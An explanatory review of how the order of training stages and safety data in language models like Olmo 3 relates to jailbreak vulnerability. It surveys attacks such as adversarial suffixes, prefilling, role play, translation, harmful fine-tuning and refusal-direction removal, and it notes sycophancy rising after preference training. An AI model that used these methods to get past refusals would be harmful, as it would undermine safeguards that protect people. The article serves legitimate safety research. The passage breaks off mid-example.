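# Order of training stages and vulnerability of language models to jailbreaks

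## Training stages, refusal and jailbreaks

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one with a long first stage of training on raw text, followed by several much shorter stages that turn the text predictor into an assistant. The finished assistant normally refuses some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to help with a request it would normally refuse.

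The order of training is one possible explanation for why jailbreaks work. A model acquires most of its knowledge in the first stage, and developers usually add examples of refusal much later and in far smaller numbers. On this view, refusal is a learned habit that leaves the model's underlying abilities intact, so a clever prompt or a little further training can get past it. The view is plausible, though the common summary, "safety comes last", is not quite accurate for the pipelines with public training data.

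### One pipeline from start to finish

Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its training data, which makes the training of its Olmo 3 models unusually easy to follow. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, the code and saved copies of the model from every stage. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights). Their later training stages build on a recipe that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 models in *Tülu 3*.

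The amounts below are for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, a variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A token is a word or a piece of one. The token figures for the last two stages are rough estimates based on the number and length of the answers.

| Stage | Data | Amount | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.93 trillion tokens | No dedicated set |
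| Midtraining | Selected web text, synthetic mathematics and code, instructions | 100 billion tokens | Possibly some, inside reused instruction data |
| Long-context extension | Long papers plus midtraining data | 50 billion tokens | As in midtraining |
| Instruction tuning (SFT) | 2.27 million requests with answers | 45 billion tokens | About 4% of prompts |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 150,000 pairs of answers | At most 5 billion tokens | About 6% of prompts |
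| Reinforcement learning (RL) | About 105,000 prompts | Over 7 billion tokens of the model's own answers | No safety category |

In pretraining the model reads a document and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The result is the base model. It continues whatever kind of document has begun: given a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer and chat data out of this stage on purpose, for reasons that had nothing to do with safety. Such data is too scarce to count for much among trillions of tokens, and its outsized effect on test scores muddies comparisons between other sources.

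Midtraining uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. The mix for Olmo 3 includes about 6 billion tokens of instruction data, formatted as plain documents with blank lines between turns. In a trial that used the special markers of chat models instead, the base model began to print the markers, and its score on a school mathematics test fell from 49 to 0. Of the instruction data, 1.1 billion tokens come from Tülu 3's fine-tuning set, which included safety prompts, so the model may see some refusals before it is trained as an assistant. The practice of saving specialised data for the end of pretraining is older than Olmo 3, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also describes it.

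Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text is now a request with an example answer, and only the answer counts towards the loss. For Olmo 3 Think's safety data, the Olmo team reused requests from Tülu 3 and had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, write the reasoning and the answers. Olmo 3 Think therefore learns at this stage to imitate how R1 handled those requests.

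Preference optimisation works on pairs. Each prompt x has a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common method, adjusts the model π to raise

log σ( (β/|y₊|) · log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − (β/|y₋|) · log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] ).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, |y| is the length of an answer in tokens, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more than the frozen copy did. β controls how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answer comes from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. This rule selects answers by the ability of the model that wrote them. The larger model probably gives the safer answer to a harmful request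 more often than not, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no example answers to imitate. In the version used for Olmo 3, a variant of a method called GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each prompt and a checker gives each a score r. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈).

If two of eight solutions to a mathematics problem are right, each right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight score the same, the group contributes nothing to training. The checker compares mathematics results with a known answer and runs tests on code, while another language model grades chat responses. No category of prompts covers safety, but about 7,000 of the chat prompts come from Tülu 3's fine-tuning set, so they may include some harmful requests. Ettinger and colleagues also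 dropped a penalty, common in older recipes, for drifting away from the starting model, and nothing in the objective directly protects the refusals that the model learned earlier.

### Where the safety examples go

Neither recipe reserves a stage for safety. Lambert and colleagues list safety as one of several core skills, alongside mathematics, coding and knowledge recall, and mix the safety examples with the rest of the training data. Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers without visible reasoning, also mixes in safety examples, but in slightly larger shares, about 5% of the SFT prompts and 10% of the DPO prompts. Commercial laboratories publish much less about their data, and some may well handle safety training differently.

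The amount of safety data is tiny compared with pretraining data. If the safety examples in Olmo 3 Think's SFT data were as long as the average example in that data, they would total a little under 2 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of everything the model trained on.

General performance seems to have strongly influenced the choice of data mix. The Olmo team added up to 100,000 examples of one category at a time to a base mix and compared benchmark scores. The published comparisons cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and chat, but not safety. Adding safety data raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9 in trials for the Think variant and lowered it from 29.0 to 27.0 in trials for the Instruct variant.

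Refusal training in these pipelines comes late, and there is little of it. A final round of training on mathematics, code, instruction-following and chat follows it. If refusal turns out to be fragile, the cause could be that refusal training came late, that there was little of it, or that other training came afterwards, and each of these would call for a different remedy.

### Levels of attack

The weakest attack is a direct request for harmful content. A safety-trained model should refuse nearly all such requests, and its failure rate on them is the baseline for evaluating other attacks.

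A stronger attacker manipulates the model's input without changing its weights. *Breaking Down the Defenses* (Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues, 2024) surveys the early work on such attacks, including role play, translation into languages with little training data, and a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, often within twenty tries. An adversarial suffix is text that an automated search finds and the attacker adds to the request; GCG is the standard test method. Such suffixes often work on commercial models whose weights the attacker has never seen, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one model. Prefilling means supplying the opening words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. It works where an interface lets the user write the start of the answer, and it exploits the concentration of refusal in the first few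 tokens.

An attacker who can train the model further doesn't need a clever prompt. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) ranks retraining first among attacks that use a model's internals, ahead of prompt search and control over how the model picks its tokens, because the damage goes deeper and lasts. The ranking treats access to the weights as a requirement, but a customer can sometimes get the same effect by sending data to a provider's fine-tuning service, which is the setting of *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026). Fine-tuning can also weaken safety when there is no attacker. Chowdhury and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues found this effect with harmless data.

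A change in training order might help at one of these levels but not at another. A model that resists adversarial suffixes well may still lose its refusals after a few hours of fine-tuning, so researchers who claim a model is robust have to specify the attack.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge. For N requests xᵢ and answers yᵢ,

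ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ J(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where J is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. The judge may be a person or a program, and the choice of judge and of requests can move the figure a good deal. So can the number of tries. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on each independent attempt, and the tester counts a request as broken if any of ten attempts works. The ASR is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

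A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless. Any comparison of training pipelines should therefore report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside ASR. Otherwise, a pipeline can look safer just because its model refuses more often.

### What "order" can mean

The order of training stages varies more than the standard diagram shows. Ettinger and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 had its long-context training before midtraining, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 had it after midtraining, and GLM 4.5 had it only after SFT. SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think rather than from the base model, because this gave better scores.

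The order of data within a stage can also vary while the order of stages stays the same. For example, a safety example could appear in the first week of pretraining or in the last. There is some reason to expect this timing to matter. The Olmo team cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so they concentrated on removing test questions from the midtraining data. They also tried an RL run that began with mathematics alone and then switched to a mix without it, and got worse results. The distinction between data order and stage order is partly a matter of naming, since pretraining and midtraining share a loss and midtraining could equally be described as the last stretch of pretraining with different text.

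The order of turns in a conversation is a matter of how people use a finished model. A user may approach a harmful request through several steps that each seem innocent, but the model's weights don't change along the way. Training can prepare a model for multi-turn conversations. For example, about 10,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct have several turns, and the two answers in each pair differ only in the last turn. But the success of a multi-turn jailbreak doesn't show whether the order of training stages contributed to it. Testing that would require changing the training order and comparing how the resulting models respond to the same conversation.

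### A testable claim

Testing whether the order of training stages affects the attack success rate would require training two models on the same examples, with the same amount of computation but in a different order, and running the same attacks on both. If order matters, their success rates should differ by more than those of two models trained with an identical recipe. If it doesn't, researchers would do better to examine the content and quantity of the safety data.

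Comparing scores from successive stages of a single pipeline cannot settle this. Lambert and colleagues' largest model averaged 87.7 on six safety tests after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after RL, but each step changed the data, the objective and the total amount of training at once. Simple explanations of such figures can also be misleading. The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when the team ran the last RL stage for about three times as long, even though the prompts had no safety category.

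The Olmo team compared RL straight after SFT with RL after both SFT and DPO. The version with DPO had the higher average, 74.1 against 71.9. The comparison measured ability, and because it left out a stage instead of reordering the stages, it tested whether DPO helps but not where DPO should go.

Even in a direct test of stage order, it is hard to hold everything else constant. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, peaks at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model. It is 5 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT for the Think variant and 8 × 10⁻⁸ in DPO. Moving safety examples from one stage to another therefore changes how strongly each example affects the weights, as well as when. The examples may also have to be changed from dialogues to documents. Moving safety data earlier also moves other data later, so either change could explain a better result.

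Testing the effect of training order can also be expensive. Training Olmo 3 Think at 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Reordering only the late stages costs a fraction of that. Testing the effect of moving safety data into pretraining requires at least two pretraining runs, and more to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs.

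## What each training stage contributes to refusal

Running a safety test on already-released checkpoints takes little compute. It shows at which stage refusal appears and whether later stages strengthen or weaken it, but it can't determine whether the order of stages matters.

### Refusal across the Olmo 3 checkpoints

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used two public sets of harmful requests: 436 from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, and 1,200 from AILuminate. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and a Claude model labelled the answer unsafe if it gave substantive help with the harmful request. The last column below shows how many requests each checkpoint fulfilled according to SORRY-Bench's own judge, a Mistral model with a much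 lower threshold for counting a request as fulfilled.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe (%) | AILuminate, unsafe (%) | SORRY-Bench, fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
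| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| RL-Zero, instruction-following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |

By far the largest drop in unsafe responses on the way to the finished assistants comes with SFT. Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the SORRY-Bench figures form a sequence, from 39.0% for the base model to 8.9% after Think SFT and 3.0% after Instruct SFT. The second round of SFT seems to have helped too, though it also taught the model to answer without visible reasoning. The base model didn't necessarily refuse the other 61% of requests, because a continuation that goes off topic also counts as safe.

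DPO raised the unsafe rate in both variants and on both sets of requests. Safety also dipped at this stage in Lambert and colleagues' largest Tülu 3 model. RL then reversed some of the increase, most clearly for Think, whose SORRY-Bench rate ended slightly below its rate after SFT. For Instruct, the unsafe rate fell on SORRY-Bench and rose a little on AILuminate, while the rate from SORRY-Bench's own judge hardly changed.

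Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The gap between 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench is four answers out of 436, and the Instruct SFT checkpoint scored 3.9% when Latif and colleagues ran it again with the same settings. So the final Instruct model is no worse than its SFT checkpoint on that measure. On AILuminate, the repeat run gave 5.4% instead of 4.8%, still far below the final model's 9.8%. The loss between SFT and the end of training is probably real there, and the scores from SORRY-Bench's own judge also suggest a loss.

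Latif and colleagues, who also propose a way to restore lost safety, found that the final Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. They caution that this gap doesn't show that reasoning training is to blame, because the two branches also differ in their data and objectives. The same objection applies to each step within a branch, as it did to the Tülu 3 scores. Language models also did all the labelling, and no human checked it.

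For the RL-Zero models, Ettinger and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO, and varied what they rewarded. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, so RL's effect on refusal depends on the reward. The model trained on general chat ended up less safe than the base model, possibly because the grading model scored full answers to harmful requests above refusals. The low unsafe rate after training on precise instructions is harder to explain, since RL supplies no example refusals to copy. That rate may reflect useless answers as much as refusals.

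### Reasoning before answering

Part of the gap between Think and Instruct might come from the act of reasoning rather than from how training changed refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can be used to test this, because a user can switch their visible reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues compared the two modes at four model sizes, on both sets of requests combined.

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, thinking off (%) | Unsafe answers, thinking on (%) |
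|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4 billion | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8 billion | 18.3 | 20.0 |

The rate rose at every size, though the rise at 8 billion parameters just misses statistical significance (p = 0.0535). The rises are larger, between 5.2 and 13.4 points, if an unsafe passage in either the reasoning or the answer counts. Some of that is unsurprising, since a reasoning section gives harmful content a second place to appear.

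No training stage can account for these differences, because the weights are the same in both modes. A model can evidently refuse less often just because it reasons before answering. The comparison between Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct therefore mixes at least two effects, and Latif and colleagues' data don't show how large each one is.

The figures so far are all for plainly worded requests, which are the weakest attack. Latif and colleagues also reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles while keeping the intent. Under the most effective style, the Qwen3 models fulfilled 93% to 95% of requests with thinking off and 98% to 99% with it on. For Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model, the figure rose from 23% on the original wording to 59%. They didn't run this test on Olmo 3, so the low rates for its Instruct variant are weak evidence of how it would respond to reworded requests.

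### The refusal direction

Refusal rates describe a model's behaviour but not what causes it. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in safety-trained models can depend on a single direction in that space, across a wide range of harmful subjects.

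The estimate is simple. Record the activations h at the point where the model is about to write the first token of its answer, once for a set of harmful requests and once for a set of harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

ρ = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests).

Removing the direction means cancelling the part of the activations that lies along ρ while the model runs. The model then complies with many requests it would have refused, and keeps most of its other abilities. This requires access to the weights, so it is mainly a concern for openly released or stolen models. It also shows that refusal can be a fairly separate mechanism added on top of a model's abilities.

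*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) followed this direction through the released checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using 60 harmful requests. The base model refused hardly any of them, and removing the direction made almost no difference. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of them, and removing the direction reduced refusals. After DPO and RL, it still refused nearly all of them, but removing the direction reduced refusals substantially more. The direction barely changed after SFT, so the later stages seem to have made refusal depend more on the existing direction.

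The result for the base model is weaker than it sounds, because a model that refuses almost nothing has almost no refusals to lose. The test would give the same result whether or not the base model represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Labunets accepts that the base model may have other mechanisms that the method misses. Labunets also treats the comparison between stages as descriptive, for the same reason as Latif and colleagues.

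### Varied refusal openings

Why would refusal of so many different requests end up in one direction? Labunets traces this to the way refusals begin. A large share of them start with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Consider the training loss on the first token r of a refusal. Its gradient with respect to the last layer's activations is

g = Wp − w_r,

where w_r is the model's output vector for token r, W holds the output vectors of all tokens, and p is the model's current prediction. Training pushes the activations the opposite way, towards w_r. If every refusal in the data begins with the same token, w_r is the same each time and the pushes largely line up, whatever the request was about.

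Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry much of the weight in a set of vectors. For the first tokens themselves it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token).

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 16 if refusals have sixteen equally common openings. More varied openings are predicted to spread refusal over more directions in the activations, which should make refusal harder to remove by cancelling just one direction.

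Labunets kept the model fixed, paired 80 harmful requests with refusals that used between one and sixteen different openings, and found that the gradients became less concentrated as the number of openings grew. A second experiment sorted existing harmful requests by how their refusals began. When the openings were more varied, the activations were more spread out, and removing one direction did less damage.

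The third is the most direct, because it changed the training. Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, so that the refusals would be new to it. The training differed between versions only in the variety of openings. Labunets compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. The versions with more varied openings kept more of their refusals when the direction was removed.

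This change to the data takes little work and doesn't require moving any stage. But the evidence comes from one small model in English, and the mathematics covers only SFT, not DPO or RL. The attack removes a single direction, so an attacker who removes several might do better. The model may also not pick up all the variety in the data, since its own refusals begin in far fewer ways than those in the dataset Labunets used. Labunets did not test whether varied openings help against jailbreak prompts.

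### Does preference training add robustness?

DPO looks harmful in the Olmo 3 table, but an earlier comparison of models from different developers suggests the opposite. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) attacked 13 open models with adversarial suffixes found by GCG. Six of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had preference-based safety training, through DPO or RL from human feedback. The others didn't. The paper measured how much a suffix raised the ASR above its level without one.

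The preference-trained models resisted the attacks much better. Suffixes made specifically for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised its attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. At a stage of the search where the rate had not risen at all for the 7-billion-parameter version and one of the Starling models, it had already risen by 40 points or more for the fine-tuned models studied closely. Suffixes also transferred poorly between models, even within the Llama 2 family, which qualifies the earlier finding that they often work on models the attacker has never seen.

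Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on answers written by the Llama 2 chat model. The resulting model refused direct requests about as reliably as the preference-trained models did, but adversarial suffixes quickly jailbroke it, so imitating the chat model's refusals did not make it as robust to these attacks.

Preference training may not explain the difference, because the two groups also differ in many other ways. Several of the preference-trained models had been tested extensively by people trying to break them, and their developers had far more safety data. To control for this, Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one with SFT and one with DPO. The two versions were about equally easy to attack. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly, and they may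 be right. Still, this is their only comparison with the same starting model and the same data, and it shows no benefit from DPO.

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of each training stage because it compares successive checkpoints of one model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1. The attack it studies exploits language models' tendency to continue patterns. A model becomes more likely to comply with a harmful request if the conversation already contains many examples of an assistant complying with such requests. Dai and Patel asked whether examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests have the same effect.

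They tested each checkpoint on 1,404 harmful requests and fitted the equation

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_harmful + 1) + β₂ log(N_harmless + 1),

where each N is the number of examples of that kind. A positive β₂ means that harmless examples make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. After SFT, β₂ was 0.092 and clearly above zero. Going from no harmless examples to 31 would then multiply the odds of complying by about 1.4. After DPO, β₂ was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and after RL it was almost the same.

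One reading is that SFT does not separate refusal from general helpfulness. Ordinary helpful exchanges make the model more compliant, and this partly carries over to harmful requests. After DPO it no longer does. Dai and Patel call preference optimisation "the critical training stage" for this change in their abstract, but they are more cautious in their discussion, where they say that the change coincides with DPO and leave open whether refusal and helpfulness have become separate inside the model.

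Harmless examples had different effects in other finished models. They made harmful compliance less likely in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, but slightly more likely in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Finishing the later stages of training therefore doesn't guarantee a particular result. In Olmo 3.1, the harmful examples still worked after DPO and RL.

### Whether the preference data explains the conflict

These findings concern different weaknesses, so they conflict less than they seem to. Latif and colleagues counted unsafe answers to direct requests, while Dai and Patel measured how far harmless context shifts the refusal rate. Both results would be correct if DPO made a model refuse slightly fewer requests overall but made its remaining refusals less sensitive to context, which is possible. The larger effect of removing the refusal direction after DPO concerns a third weakness, to attackers with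 access to the weights. The models also differ in size, from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Why DPO made Olmo 3 less safe on direct requests is still unclear. The DPO preference data for both variants contains some safety examples, but including them evidently wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

The way the pairs are built may matter more, since Think's strong-against-weak pairs don't guarantee that the preferred answer is the safer one. The Qwen3 measurements allow a rough estimate of how often the preferred answer is safer. With thinking on, the 0.6-billion-parameter model that writes the rejected answers gave unsafe answers to 53% of harmful requests. Latif and colleagues didn't test the 32-billion-parameter model that writes the preferred answers, but the 8-billion-parameter model did so for 20%. If the 32-billion-parameter model has the same 20% rate and the two models' failures are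 independent, about 42% of pairs on harmful requests would favour a safe answer over an unsafe one, about 9% would favour an unsafe answer over a safe one, and in the rest the two answers wouldn't differ in safety.

On these assumptions, half of the safety pairs teach nothing about refusal, and the rest favour it by more than four to one. The rest of the preference data is therefore a likelier cause of the rise in unsafe answers. Those pairs reward the more capable answer to ordinary requests, and this could lead the model to answer harmful requests more fully too.

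Something similar happens with sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement that serves to please the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of such agreement more than doubles after DPO and stays high through RL. Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data has 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs and 125,000 pairs in which a GPT model judged the answers. Training on only the strong-against-weak pairs produced more sycophancy than training on only the GPT-judged pairs. So preference data can shift a behaviour that it doesn't target, and the method of choosing the pairs affects how much. Whether the same holds for refusal is untested.

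Developers may also fail to notice the loss because they tune DPO for other things. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* compares DPO learning rates by an average score that leaves out safety. Ettinger and colleagues found that the best amount of preference data varies by task. Performance on chat and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while performance on competition mathematics kept improving beyond that. Refusal might peak at a different amount, perhaps a smaller one, but their published comparison also leaves out safety.

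A developer can instead build the pairs around refusal. For a harmful request, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) samples several answers from the model itself and keeps a pair only when one answer is a refusal and the other is unsafe, with the refusal always preferred. None of the studies above ran the cleanest test of the data explanation, which would be to run DPO twice from the same SFT checkpoint, once with pairs like these and once with the strong-against-weak pairs on the same prompts.

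Even well-chosen pairs may not be enough, because the effect of DPO also depends on the starting model. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) followed several models through SFT and then DPO. After DPO, the higher of two refusal rates fell from 92.8% to 86.1% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but rose from 92.8% to 96.2% in a Llama model. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models with matching refusal rates after SFT diverged under the same DPO recipe.

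The starting point for DPO matters most when the model doesn't refuse at all. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach refusal to a small Brazilian Portuguese model with DPO. All three came before any safety SFT, and all three failed. In one, the training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 harmful requests it hadn't seen in training.

The DPO objective explains how this can happen, because it rewards a relative gain and doesn't require the preferred answer to become likely. If the probability of a refusal rises from one in a billion to one in a million while the harmful answer's probability stays the same, the relative gain is a thousandfold, but users see no difference. SFT instead trains the model directly to produce the refusal. The evidence is thin, with only 16 requests and one small model, but it suggests that order matters, because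 DPO may only be able to strengthen refusal once SFT has made refusals reasonably likely.

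## Why refusal learned late can be shallow

The argument that late safety training leaves a weakness usually has four steps:

1. Pretraining gives a model broad abilities, including some that could help a person do harm.
2. Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than pretraining does.
3. Safety training changes how the model responds to those inputs but leaves the abilities in place.
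4. An input outside that range can therefore still bring out a harmful answer.

There is strong evidence that base models have harmful abilities. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on HEx-PHI, a public set of 330 harmful instructions. The base models gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the instructions, respectively, while the assistants built on them did so for 0% and 2%.

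Safety training is also narrow, since safety examples make up such a small share of the data, and refusal does not seem to spread very far beyond those examples. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, found that GPT-4 often answered natural rewordings of questions it refused in their original form.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training only makes existing refusal patterns more likely, which would mean that the model's harmful abilities survive. This argument is indirect because it relies on studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Fine-tuning gives better evidence. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Six updates are surely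 too few to teach a model the knowledge behind those answers, so the model must have had most of it already.

These claims support the conclusion reasonably well, but none of them is about when safety training happens. Safety training could be just as narrow, and leave just as much intact, if it came earlier. Its timing matters only if training late helps make one of the claims true.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

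Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the argument much of its present form by proposing two ways in which safety training fails.

Competing objectives arise when what a model learned in pretraining and instruction tuning conflicts with what it learned in safety training. Suppose a developer has trained a model not to reveal how novels end. A user asks for an ending and tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. Instruction tuning favours following the request for a cheerful opening, which looks harmless. Once the model has written the agreement, pretraining favours a natural continuation, and a sudden refusal would be an odd one.

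Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can handle an input because of its pretraining, but its safety training didn't cover that kind of input. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to reveal the endings of novels, using only English examples. If a user asks in Welsh how a novel ends, and the model learned enough Welsh in pretraining to understand the question, it may answer.

In the spring of 2023, Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks and tried 30 methods in all on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. On 32 harmful requests in their original wording, GPT-4 complied with 3% and Claude with none. The best single attack worked on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and at least one attack worked for each request on both models. The controls fit the explanation, since asking GPT-4 for an agreeable opening worked on 22% of requests and asking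 for a neutral greeting worked on 6%, though this is a difference of only five requests.

Making models larger did not remove this weakness and sometimes created a new one. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests written in a particular encoding, so the encoding didn't work as an attack. GPT-4 could read these requests and complied with about a third of them.

Newer models have replaced all three behind those success rates, and developers now routinely train on jailbreak-style requests. The Tülu 3 data, for instance, includes WildJailbreak, a large set of them. But training against particular attacks already had limits in 2023, when Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack but other attacks still worked on it. The broader weakness also remains in newer models. Latif and colleagues' rewordings, for example, got past many of Claude Opus 4.8's refusals. *Exposing the Systematic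 Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found the latest open-weight models still vulnerable to forced openings, with larger models generally no safer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites two real cyberattacks, from 2025 and early 2026, in which intruders got past commercial models' refusals through role play or persistent reframing.

Neither failure mode depends on the order of training. Objectives can compete even when a model learns them all at once, and safety data can leave out a language such as Welsh at any stage of training. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution may need to include human values in pretraining, but they tested only finished models.

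### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when it changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of its answer. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a request x and an answer y, the divergence at position k is

D_k = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) · log[ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<k₎) ],

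where y₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before position k and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. The aligned model is the one with safety training. D_k is zero where the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions move apart.

Qi and colleagues computed the divergence D_k along harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 had written to the HEx-PHI instructions. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Each assistant predicted the next token much as its base model did once part of a harmful answer was in place.

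Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, report values for Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence starts at about 1.8 and falls to about 0.5. They also counted the tokens to which the base model clearly gave more weight than the assistant did. That count fell from 45 to 35 in harmful contexts and from 30 to 25 in harmless ones. Some of the early concentration may therefore come from turning a text predictor into an assistant, and have little to do with safety. (The count compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 assistant, so differences between the two releases may also play a part.)

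The Llama 2 chat model began its responses to 96% of the HEx-PHI instructions with one of two refusal phrases. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's responses with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. Both base models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach them to begin with one.

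Conversely, a chat model can be made to comply with a harmful request by starting its answer for it. Attacks on the Llama 2 chat model succeeded 42% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57% of the time with forty tokens.

Shallowness also helps explain other attacks. Searches for adversarial suffixes usually look for text that makes an agreeable opening likely, and the model then continues from that opening. Sampling many answers under varied settings raises the chance that at least one won't open with a refusal. In the six-update fine-tuning experiment, the loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most.

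### A toy example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an assistant opens with a refusal with probability 0.98 and always completes a refusal that it has begun. Otherwise it starts to answer, and from then on it behaves exactly like its base model, which completes a harmful answer 70% of the time once it has begun one. Then

P(harmful answer) = 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014

P(harmful answer, given a forced opening) = 0.70.

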